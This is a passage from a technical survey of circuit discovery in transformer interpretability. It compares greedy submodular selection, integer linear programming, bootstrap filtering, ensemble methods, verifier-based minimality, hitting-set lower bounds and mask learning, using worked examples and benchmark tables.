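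Requiring connectivity weakens the bound even when F is monotone and submodular, because a greedy search may have to use many edges to reach one valuable node. *A Radius-Sensitive Approximation Algorithm for Connected Submodular Maximization* (Cervenjak, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a tree with k edges whose nodes have the highest combined value. This can be used to find a connected group of mutated genes that accounts for as many cancer patients as possible. Earlier algorithms guaranteed a share of the best possible value proportional to 1/√k or 1/r, where the radius r is the greatest distance from the centre of the best tree to any of its nodes. The new algorithm guarantees a share proportional to 1/r^ε for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, which falls more slowly as r grows, but its running time rises steeply as ε shrinks.

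This is an advance for very large trees, but the new formula's constant factor keeps its guarantee at or below 1/432 (0.23%) of the optimal value. For a tree with 100 edges and a radius of 2, one of the older formulas guarantees 31%. When the radius is 1, every node is next to the centre, and ordinary greedy selection guarantees 63%.

A transformer is close to this easy case. Suppose F is monotone and submodular and depends only on which heads and MLPs the circuit uses. Two edges are enough to connect any head or MLP, so a limit of k edges allows k/2 greedy choices. The best valid circuit has fewer than k components, because each needs its own outgoing edge. By the argument in the proof, k/2 steps leave at most e^(−1/2), or 61%, of the gap to the optimum, which guarantees 39% of the optimum. Connectivity is therefore a smaller obstacle in a transformer than the assumptions about F.

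### Uses in neural networks

The theory has worked best for compressing networks. In *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022) choose which neurons of a layer to keep, then refit the next layer's weights so that its input changes as little as possible. They prove that the reduction in error has a positive submodularity ratio γ if the neurons' activations are linearly independent, which is likely when there are more training examples than neurons. This gives an approximation guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ), although even their lower bound on γ is NP-hard to compute.

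Their objective is monotone because refitting can always give an unhelpful neuron zero weight. A circuit keeps the model's original weights, so adding a negative name mover can lower its performance. Refitting the weights would prevent this, but the circuit would no longer describe the original model.

Other methods use objectives that are submodular by design. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) selects expert subnetworks using an objective in which an expert counts for less if it is similar to those already chosen, and proves the 63% guarantee for this objective. The guarantee applies to that measure of diversity, not to the behaviour of the finished model.

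Research on image classifiers has moved away from assuming that the objective is submodular. *Less is More* (2024) explains a classifier's decision by greedily choosing image regions, with an objective it assumes is monotone and submodular. A follow-up, also titled *Less is More* (2025), keeps the greedy search but no longer requires either property. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that interactions between regions may prevent the objective from being exactly submodular.

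Submodularity has so far been mainly a theoretical option for circuit selection. In the closest application, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) selects attention heads in Pythia-410M without a connectivity constraint. The prompts contain different numbers of two symbols, and the goal is to find the heads that make the model's answer depend on the counts. A greedy search adds up to 12 heads from a shortlist, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen. The score combines how much of the effect disappears when the heads are removed with how well patching them reproduces the effect.

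Li and colleagues prove the 1 − e^(−γ) guarantee for a simplified version of this score, assuming it is monotone and its ratio γ is positive. The score their search maximizes also penalizes overshooting, and they found that adding a head sometimes lowered it, so the guarantee does not apply. Greedy selection still scored between 1% and 11% higher than ranking heads by individual patching effects. The comparison somewhat favours greedy selection, because the ranking used patching in only one direction, while the score also covers the other direction and removal.

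Vaidyanathan and colleagues also evaluate heads in groups, but without any guarantee. Their method learns which sets of heads have a large joint effect, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. This worked better than training it on single heads. Yet with one configuration per model, its faithfulness score averaged 0.59 over 15 combinations of model and task, the same as for exact patching of each head alone. Its clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the slowest task took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching.

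## Exact selection by integer linear programming

Greedy selection can miss a much better set even when its 63% guarantee holds. If the objective is a plain sum of scores, software can often find the best valid circuit, although the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. Nikankin and colleagues do this by writing circuit selection as an integer linear program (ILP), an optimization problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables.

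### The program line by line

The program has a variable x(e) for every edge, which is 1 if the circuit contains the edge and 0 if not. It also has a variable y(v) for every component, which is 1 if the circuit uses the component. The solver maximizes Σ a(e)·x(e), the total score of the selected edges, under these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σ x(e) ≤ k | The circuit has at most k edges. |
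| y(s) = y(t) = 1 | The circuit uses the input and the output. |
| x(e) ≤ y(u) and x(e) ≤ y(v), for each edge e from u to v | A selected edge makes both its ends count as used. |
| Σ x(e) over the edges out of u ≥ y(u), for each u except t | Every used component has a selected edge leading out. |
| Σ x(e) over the edges into v ≥ y(v), for each v except s | Every used component has a selected edge leading in. |
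| Σ x(e) over the edges with a(e) > 0 ≥ r·k | Optional: positive edges fill at least a share r of the limit. |

The two constraints on incoming and outgoing edges are the local rules that guarantee validity in a graph without cycles. They apply only to used components, so the program also needs the constraint above them. Without it, the solver could avoid the connectivity rules by selecting an edge and leaving both its ends marked as unused. Requiring the circuit to include the input and output excludes the empty circuit.

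For GPT-2 small, this gives a large but manageable program with 32,491 edge variables, 158 component variables and about 65,000 constraints. By contrast, Mmunin's *Integer linear programming* describes a program that finds reaction pathways in cells and has one constraint for every way of cutting the source off from the target.

In the example graph with components A and B, the constraints tie the two edges of each route together. The circuit can include s→A only if it uses A, and it can use A only if it includes both s→A and A→t. The program therefore reduces to choosing y(A) and y(B) to

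maximize 0.55·y(A) + 1.30·y(B), subject to 2·y(A) + 2·y(B) ≤ k,

with at least one of the two equal to 1. For k = 2 the answer is the route through B, with a score of 1.30.

### Branch and bound

Solvers usually begin by dropping the whole-number requirement, so that a variable can be 0.5, for example. This gives an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. Its optimum is an upper bound on the score of any valid circuit, because allowing fractions cannot lower the best score. If the solution contains only whole numbers, it is the best circuit. Otherwise the solver branches by picking a fractional variable and solving two smaller problems, one with the variable set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. It discards a branch when its upper bound is no higher than the score of the best valid circuit found so far.

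With k = 3 in the example, the linear program selects all of B and half of A, which gives an upper bound of 1.30 + 0.275 = 1.575. The solver then branches on A. Without A, the best solution is the route through B, which is a valid circuit and scores 1.30. With A, the limit leaves room for only half of B, so the bound is 0.55 + 0.65 = 1.20. No circuit in this branch can beat 1.30, so the search ends.

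Solvers also use cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any valid circuit. In the example, the size limit implies that y(A) + y(B) is at most 1.5. The sum must be a whole number, so it is at most 1. Adding this constraint lowers the first bound to 1.30, and the solver doesn't need to branch. Choosing good cuts is difficult in a large problem, so Paulus, Zarpellon and colleagues use machine learning to do it in *Learning To Cut By Looking Ahead*.

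The optimality gap is the difference between the upper bound and the best score so far, often given as a percentage. If a solver had found the route through B but not yet branched, its gap would be 0.275, or 21% of 1.30. A solver that runs out of time can still return its best circuit along with the remaining gap. Nikankin and colleagues used an open-source solver, CBC, and report neither solving times nor gaps.

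A gap of zero proves that no valid circuit with at most k edges has a higher total of these particular scores. Another circuit may have the same total, or one so close that the difference is meaningless. To check, a researcher can add a constraint that forbids the circuit just found and solve again to find the next-best one. Repeating this would show how many circuits score nearly as high.

The best circuit of one size also may not contain the best circuit of a smaller size. With the extra edge from A to B used earlier, which scores 0.90, the best two-edge circuit is s→B→t, and the best three-edge circuit is s→A→B→t, which drops s→B. The best four-edge circuit includes s→B again. Someone studying how a mechanism grows with the size limit would see a strong edge disappear and return for reasons unrelated to the model.

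For large circuits, we can bound the benefit of an exact solver without running one. No valid circuit can have a higher total score than the k highest-scoring edges. In GPT-2 small, 312 edges are enough to connect every component to the input and output, so a simple method can take the top k − 312 edges and use the remaining 312 for connections. With absolute scores, this loses at most the combined score of the lowest 312 of the top k edges. That is at most 9.6% of the top-k total when the circuit contains 10% of the graph, or 3,249 edges, and at most 1.9% when it contains 50%. An exact solver can therefore improve much on this method only for small circuits.

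### The bootstrap filter and the positive-negative ratio

Nikankin and colleagues combine the ILP with two techniques for handling the signs of the scores. They computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the training data and found that some edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. These were 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores for GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice.

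Their bootstrap filter removes edges with unreliable scores before selection. It scores every edge on τ bootstrap resamples of the prompts. If an edge's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ across the resamples, the filter computes the interval

μ ± z·σ/√τ, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

It keeps the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the side of μ's sign, and uses μ as the new score.

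This formula makes the filter much more lenient than 95% confidence suggests. Each resample is as large as the dataset, so σ already estimates the standard error of the edge's average score. Dividing it by √τ gives the error from drawing only τ resamples, not the error from having a limited number of prompts. With τ = 10, the interval is ±0.62σ instead of ±1.96σ. If the threshold were zero, an edge with no true effect would pass more than half the time instead of 5% of the time. An edge could also pass with the opposite sign in about a quarter of its resamples. More resamples would make the filter even more lenient by shrinking the interval further. A threshold above zero would make it stricter, but Nikankin and colleagues don't report the value they used.

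The other device is the positive-negative ratio r, the share of the size limit reserved for positive edges. In the ILP, r only sets a minimum number of positive edges, so the solver can choose any positive edges, not necessarily the highest-scoring ones.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this constraint with nine values of r from 0.3 to 0.9, and the results are puzzling. For GPT-2 small on IOI, CMD was 0.0416 for every value up to 0.55. From 0.6 upwards it was 0.0370, the same as with no constraint. But if the best unconstrained circuits meet a minimum of 0.9, they also meet a minimum of 0.3, so the solver should return them in both cases. Ties between circuits, early stopping or an error in the code could explain the difference. The best value of r gave the same CMD as the plain ILP on four of the six combinations of model and task, so there is little evidence that the constraint helps.

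### Results on public data

Nikankin and colleagues compared all the methods with the benchmark's backward greedy search, using EAP-IG scores throughout. The table gives their main results.

| Data and measure | Method | GPT-2 IOI | Qwen-2.5 IOI | Gemma-2 IOI | Qwen-2.5 MCQA | Gemma-2 MCQA | Gemma-2 ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, CMD (lower is better) | Greedy | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
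| | ILP | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| | Filter | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.326 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| | ILP + filter | 0.096 | 0.284 | 0.030 | 0.329 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Validation, CPR (higher is better) | Greedy | 2.930 | 2.255 | 5.441 | 1.242 | 1.822 | 1.922 |
| | ILP | 2.915 | 2.193 | 5.349 | 1.384 | 1.824 | 1.920 |
| | Filter | 3.187 | 2.620 | 5.609 | 1.255 | 1.914 | 1.985 |
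| | ILP + filter | 3.177 | 2.589 | 5.441 | 1.351 | 1.926 | 2.010 |
| Test, CMD | Greedy | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.046 |
| | ILP + ratio | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| Test, CPR | Greedy | 2.490 | 2.266 | 5.616 | 1.061 | 1.877 | 1.910 |
| | ILP + filter | 2.506 | 2.509 | 5.452 | 1.093 | 1.915 | 1.892 |

On validation data, the ILP used alone beat greedy search on three of the six combinations by CMD and on two by CPR. Its one sizeable gain, in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice, was measured on only 50 validation questions. These results are roughly what we would expect if exact selection made no difference.

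The bootstrap filter had larger effects. It raised CPR on all six combinations but worsened CMD on four of them, and CMD was eleven times as high for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges may act as regularization and make a circuit behave more like the whole model. The CMD results don't support this as a general explanation. Improving CPR on every combination also depended on using ten resamples. With five or fifteen, the filter did worse than greedy search on one of the six.

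For the test set, Nikankin and colleagues chose the ILP with the ratio for CMD and the ILP with the filter for CPR. Each beat greedy search on four of the six model-task combinations. The improvements in CMD were all below 0.003, while CMD was 0.010 worse for Gemma-2 on IOI, so the average CMD was slightly worse than with greedy search. The CPR result doesn't isolate the effect of the solver, because on validation data the filter did better without the ILP on three of the six combinations.

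### The shared task and the ensemble methods

The organizers of the 2025 shared task evaluated submissions on private test data. Nikankin and colleagues' main rivals kept the usual selection method and improved the scores. *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines several scoring methods in the hope that their biases differ. Its parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. Averaging worked better than taking the largest score, which resembles a union of the circuits, or the smallest, which resembles their intersection. The sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores and trains a mask for 1,000 steps. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of all four methods.

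| Method (private test data) | GPT-2 IOI: CMD, CPR | Qwen-2.5 IOI: CMD, CPR | Qwen-2.5 MCQA: CMD, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG baseline | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.73 | 0.05, 1.15 |
| ILP, ratio and filter | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02, 2.11 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.07, 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03, 2.37 | 0.02, 1.71 | 0.07, 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |

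The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR on all three combinations, tying with the parallel ensemble on one. Its average CMD was no better than the baseline's. The ILP submission did not beat the baseline on either measure for any combination.

Arad and colleagues judge the ILP submission more favourably, calling its CMD especially strong, but their baseline figures seem to come from the wrong test set. Their table presents all results as private, yet its EAP-IG values for these three combinations match the public-test values that Mondorf and colleagues copied from the original benchmark paper. The table above uses the private-test baseline that Mondorf and colleagues report.

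The ILP submission also covered six other combinations. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.07 on five of them, but 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, where EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.14 on the public test. Arad and colleagues don't explain this failure. The filter is a plausible cause, since it raised CMD from 0.14 to 0.33 for Qwen-2.5 on the same task.

The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its method, Isolating Path Effects, reached a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small on IOI but 0.57 for Qwen-2.5.

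### Why a higher total hardly changed faithfulness

Nikankin and colleagues report that the ILP clearly beat greedy search on total score in early experiments, though they give no figures. Faithfulness hardly improved, which they attribute to a gap between attribution scores and the "ground truth" importance of each edge. They expect that better scores could make exact selection worthwhile.

In the example graph, inaccurate scores can make an exact solver select the wrong route. Suppose the true value of s→A is 0.60 instead of 0.05, and that of s→B is 0.50 instead of 0.90. The route through A is then worth 1.10 and the route through B 0.90. The solver still selects the route through B and proves that it is optimal for the scores it received. Maximizing a noisy total also tends to select edges whose errors happen to be positive, a bias biologists have found in their own searches.

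There is only weak evidence that filtering out the noisiest scores makes the solver more useful, as it should if poor scores were the whole problem. With the filter, the ILP had a lower CMD than greedy search on five of six combinations, compared with three without it, but three of the five improvements were below 0.001. The filtered ILP had a better CPR than greedy search on three of the six.

Better scores for single edges would not remove additivity error. Following a decomposition that Gong and colleagues use for attention heads, we can write the damage from corrupting a set S of omitted edges as

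Δ(S) = Σ μ(e) + Σ I(e, f) + …,

where μ(e) is the effect of corrupting edge e alone, the next sum covers all pairs of edges in S, and further sums cover groups of three or more. The pair term I(e, f) is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, which is also how *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction between two edges. The ILP's objective includes only the first sum.

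Some of these interactions arise from the way edges follow one another. Take a head that reads only from the input and writes only to the output. Corrupting the edge into it does the same damage as corrupting the edge out of it, and corrupting both does no more. The score objective nevertheless counts the damage twice. On a route through three such heads it would count it four times, so the objective can favour long routes over short ones that matter equally. (The example graph ignores this, since the two edges of each route have different values.)

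Backups cause the opposite error. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and patching effects in the intact model, so no score based on these quantities can distinguish them, however precisely we measure them. It is also doubtful that each edge has a true score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's patching effect includes interactions with other components, so it depends on their states.

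The best test of the two explanations is to give a selection method exact scores. *FlyHack* (2026) does this in ten versions of a model of the fly's visual system, whose wiring follows that of the real brain. The researchers measured the effect of each of the model's 604 connections, then kept the top-ranked connections and removed the rest. They counted how many connections the model needed to detect motion correctly in at least six of eight clips. Plain EAP needed all 604. The median was 320 with an integrated-gradients estimate and also 320 with exact effects, so exact scores gave no improvement over the better estimate.

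The fly model is not a transformer, and the test used top-k selection instead of an ILP. But the result agrees with the mixed results in language models, where exact patching scores sometimes gave worse circuits than EAP-IG. Better scores would probably help where EAP-IG still misses important edges, but they are unlikely to make the sum of scores a close substitute for faithfulness.

*FlyHack* also reports a case where a connectivity constraint would have mattered. When the researchers replaced omitted connections with their average activity on the same clip, instead of removing them, greedy search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from a light-sensing cell to the output. The averages carried information about the clip, so the small sets looked sufficient without forming a working circuit.

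The benchmark may also understate the solver's benefit, because exact selection can make the most difference in small circuits, which count for little in CPR and CMD. With the benchmark's circuit sizes and trapezoid rule, the five smallest circuits (0.1% to 2% of the edges) together get 3.4% of the weight. Raising faithfulness by 0.2 in all five would raise CPR by only 0.007, so a real improvement in the circuits that people can read could be hard to distinguish from the other differences in the table. Faithfulness at each size would show whether this happened, but Nikankin and colleagues report only the totals.

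An ILP could in principle include pair terms, with an extra variable for each pair of edges. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs, which is too many to measure. A shortlist of 300 edges has 44,850 pairs, which might be feasible to measure, but the program would still leave out interactions among three or more edges.

Another approach is to learn scores from runs in which many edges are corrupted at once. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) draws a random circuit size at each training step, leaves roughly that many top-scoring edges clean and corrupts the rest. It then adjusts all the scores to increase the logit difference. The final circuit is simply the k edges with the highest scores. In September 2026 the method led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, a far larger difference than any selection rule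 has made.

Much of that lead comes from circuits that outperform the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method's released circuits of whole components on twelve combinations of model and task. Their results imply an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with about 0.75 typically for randomly scored edges. Training on sets of edges greatly improved the quantity the method maximized, which was performance rather than resemblance to the model. Choosing the right objective seems to matter more than proving that a solution is optimal.

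### Larger models and known circuits

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the ILP scales poorly with the number of edges, and they left Llama-3.1 out of their main experiments because of the computation required. The number of edges depends on how many layers and heads a model has, not on its parameter count. Gemma-2 2B has about 74,000 edges, Qwen-2.5 0.5B about 180,000 and Llama-3.1 8B about 1.6 million, counted the same way as for GPT-2 small. A program for Llama-3.1 would need over 3 million constraints just to keep its edge and component variables consistent. The solver also has to be run again for each of the benchmark's nine sizes, whereas top-k needs only one sorted list.

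The most direct test of exact selection would be to check, on a network whose circuit is already known, whether the proven optimum contains more of the correct edges than the greedy solution. The benchmark includes such a network, but Arad and colleagues report no results on it for any submission to the shared task. The network is unlikely to be too large for this test, since the known circuits in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* come from small networks of this kind, and the largest has 66 edges.

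## Minimality judged by the model's behaviour

An exact solver finds the circuit with the highest total score, but that total is only loosely related to faithfulness. We can instead test each candidate circuit by running the model, and look for the smallest one that is faithful enough. The test might require the circuit's logit difference to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full model's. This avoids the error from assuming that scores add, but every test takes at least one run of the model, and "smallest" can mean several things.

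### Four notions of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four notions of a minimal circuit and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six nodes:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR (exclusive or), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal nodes cancel in pairs, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and sets the rest to 0. It passes the test if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 pass.

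| Notion | Requirement for a circuit that passes | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one node is essential: removing it makes the circuit fail. | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Every node is essential. | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes makes the circuit fail. | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer nodes passes. | v₁ | 1 |

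The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, but it isn't locally minimal because v₆ does nothing. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is locally minimal because it fails if any one node is removed. It isn't subset-minimal, though, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing both leaves a circuit that passes. The pair v₂ and v₄ is subset-minimal because neither node works alone, although v₁ alone does. Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output.

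Quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement. In this network, every circuit that passes has the property.

### Deleting components one at a time

ACDC searches for a small circuit by going through the graph once and deleting each component whose removal leaves a circuit that still passes the behavioural test. Repeating this until no deletion succeeds gives a locally minimal circuit.

Binary search is much faster. It puts the components in a fixed order and tries deleting the first half. If the remaining circuit passes, it tries deleting the first three quarters; otherwise, it tries the first quarter. It continues until the circuit passes but would fail if the next component in the order were also deleted. That component is essential, so the circuit is quasi-minimal.

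| Search | Guarantee | Tests for n components | Tests for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 15 |
| One pass | Subset-minimal, if the test is monotone | n | 32,491 |
| Repeated passes | Locally minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 528 million |

Suppose we search the toy network in order from v₆ to v₁. The first pass deletes only v₆. Each of the other five nodes is then essential, so further passes delete nothing. Binary search happens to do better. It deletes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together and stops at v₁, v₂ and v₃, but it also misses the circuit containing only v₁.

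This problem does not arise if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose one pass of the search ends with circuit C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes the test. Take a component x that is in C but not in C′. When the search tried to delete x, the circuit still contained all of C, so removing x left a circuit that contained C′. By monotonicity, that circuit would have passed, and the search would have deleted x. But x is in C, so no such C′ exists and C is subset-minimal.

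The XOR test is not monotone, since v₁ passes alone but fails when v₂ is added. Ordinary faithfulness isn't monotone either, because of the negative name movers.

### Verifying a circuit on a whole region of inputs

A circuit that passes on a few examples may fail on nearly identical inputs. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a neural network verifier, software that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. They place the model and the circuit side by side with a shared input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. Like an ILP solver, the verifier uses branch and bound, here bounding the difference between the two outputs.

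They tested this on four small vision models. For each batch of three images, they ran the one-pass search twice, first testing the circuits only on the images, then requiring a proof for the regions around those images. In the table, "robust" is the share of circuits that the verifier could certify for those regions.

| Task | Components in the model | Tested on images: size, robust, time | Verified: size, robust, time |
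|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 72 filters | 16.5, 46.5%, 0.23 s | 19.2, 100%, 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6, 19.2%, 0.31 s | 15.8, 100%, 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9, 27.6%, 0.11 s | 29.6, 100%, 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8, 9.5%, 0.01 s | 6.8, 100%, 180 s |

The 100% figures follow from the method, which deletes a component only after the verifier proves that the remaining circuit passes. The more informative result is that requiring this proof added only about one to three components on average. The increase depends on the size of the region. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, the verified circuits grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so they simplified the model very little. None of the circuits tested only on the images were robust at that setting.

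The verifier can also cover the values that replace the omitted components. It then checks every set of values that the full model could produce for some input in the region, instead of using only zeros or averages. On MNIST, the circuits verified this way had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for those found with zeros. On CIFAR-10, with a strict tolerance, they kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and each took about 90 minutes to compute.

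These models are tiny (the MNIST network has 10,479 parameters), and each circuit explains how a model treats at most three images and their near copies, rather than a general behaviour. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers, so the method is far from usable on GPT-2 small.

Verification can make the test monotone if it requires the circuit to match the model for every input in the region and for every set of values that the omitted components could take there. Moving a component into the circuit then only narrows the range of values it can take, so it shouldn't make the circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues prove this under the assumption that if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a single input exists that produces both sets of values.

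Taken literally, this assumption fails in almost any network with more than one layer, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. Hadad and colleagues don't show that it holds for the networks they tested. Their circuits still pass the verified test, but the proof that they are subset-minimal may not apply.

### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

A one-pass search can end with a subset-minimal circuit that is much larger than necessary. To find out how far it is from the smallest, we need a lower bound on the size of any circuit that passes. Hadad and colleagues get one from blocking sets, which are groups of components such that every passing circuit contains at least one member of each group. If the test is monotone, a group is a blocking set exactly when the full model fails the test with the whole group removed.

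Suppose a behaviour needs head H and at least one of the heads J and K. The full model fails if H is removed or if J and K are both removed, so {H} and {J, K} are blocking sets. A circuit that passes must contain at least one member of each. In the gate terms used earlier, an essential input to an AND gate is a blocking set by itself, and the inputs to an OR gate together form one.

A set that contains at least one member of every blocking set is called a hitting set. Under a monotone test, the smallest hitting set is also the smallest circuit that passes:

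- Every circuit that passes is a hitting set. If it missed some blocking set, it would lie inside what remains of the model without that set, and the remaining model would then pass too.
- Every hitting set passes. If it failed, the components outside it would form a blocking set that it doesn't hit.

In the example, the smallest hitting sets are {H, J} and {H, K}.

This leads to an algorithm that tests the removal of every single component, then every pair, then every group of three, and collects the blocking sets. After each stage, it computes the smallest set that hits every blocking set found so far. This problem is NP-hard, but it can be written as a simple integer program that solvers often handle well. No circuit that passes the test can be smaller than this set, because it must hit the same blocking sets. If the set itself passes, it is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the example,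 single removals give only the blocking set {H}, so the lower bound is one. H alone fails the test. After the pairs are tested, the smallest hitting set is {H, J}, which passes, so the minimum is two.

On the MNIST network, testing groups of up to three neurons already takes thousands of verifier calls per image. Some circuits from the one-pass search were the same size as the lower bound, and some hitting sets passed the test themselves, which would make them provably the smallest. For one image, the method returned an empty circuit because the test was too easy to pass. In GPT-2 small, even testing every pair of edges would take too long.

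The bound can be badly wrong if the test is not monotone. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ makes the XOR network fail the test, so the algorithm would treat each of these nodes as a blocking set and conclude that no circuit has fewer than five nodes, even though v₁ alone passes. On the MNIST network, no circuit was smaller than its lower bound, as we would expect if the test behaves monotonically there in practice.

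### Complexity and its assumptions

Finding the smallest circuit that passes is NP-hard, even when the test is monotone and uses a single input. To show this, we can turn any hitting set problem into a network with a neuron for each element and each set. A set's neuron outputs 1 if the circuit contains at least one of the set's elements, and the network's output requires all the set neurons. A circuit passes only if it keeps every set neuron and at least one element of each set, so the smallest circuit contains a smallest hitting set.

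Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They prove that many are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough. A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find, and they introduce the binary search that finds one.

Such results depend on unproved assumptions. An NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which is still open. Claims that a problem needs exponential time usually rest on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which stated that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a separate proof from OpenAI refuted ETH. Lower bounds that assumed ETH have therefore lost their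 support, though some may still be true. NP-hardness results are unaffected.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some problems remain hard even when certain features of the model or circuit are small. Such results usually assume that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ. ETH implies that they do, so its refutation removes one argument for the assumption without disproving it.

The refutation has no practical use for circuit discovery. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

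Even without further assumptions, a search that learns about the model only by testing circuits can need a very large number of tests to find the smallest circuit that passes. Suppose the test passes every circuit with more than half of the components, plus one circuit with exactly half. This test is monotone, but the search can discover that the smaller circuit passes only by testing it. With 34 components, there are about 2.3 billion circuits of that size to try. This is a worst case, and real networks have structure that a search can use.

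Requiring a circuit to match the model on every possible input can make the problem even harder. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) analyses the related problem of removing inputs from a fixed system without changing its decisions. A single counterexample shows that an input can't be removed, but proving that it can be removed is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. One digit classifier needed 11 of its 16 image blocks to keep its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 to keep them on all possible inputs. Likewise, a circuit that is minimal on a set of prompts may be too small to match the model on every input.

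### Learning a mask

Edge Pruning replaces separate tests with gradient descent on a mask. An edge with a mask value of 1 carries its clean activation, an edge with a value of 0 carries the corrupted one, and values in between give a mixture. Training adjusts all the masks together to minimize the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, subject to

1 − |H|/|G| ≥ c,

where |H| is the number of edges kept, |G| is the number in the graph, and c is the required sparsity. Many edges are corrupted at every step, so the training responds to their joint effects. However, gradient descent can settle on a solution that is only locally good, so the final circuit has none of the four minimality guarantees.

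In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) use EAP to shorten the training. They discard edges with very low scores, then initialise the masks of the remaining edges from their scores. Mondorf and colleagues' sequential ensemble uses a similar idea. The table gives results for GPT-2 small on IOI, where each circuit keeps about 6% of the edges.

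| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | – | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid was about as faithful as Edge Pruning and took 46% less time, but it was still almost 400 times slower than EAP. The hybrid also kept four S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. EAP missed some of these heads at the same sparsity because their individual scores were low. EAP is therefore safer as a lenient first filter than as the final selection rule, at least in this model and task.

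### Whether a minimal circuit is unique

A proof that no smaller circuit passes doesn't rule out other passing circuits of the same size. In the example with H, J and K, {H, J} and {H, K} are equally small. Simas proves that the smallest sufficient set of inputs is unique if every combination of input values can occur, but there may be several such sets if some combinations can't. Components of a network resemble the latter case, because their values depend on one another and many combinations never occur.

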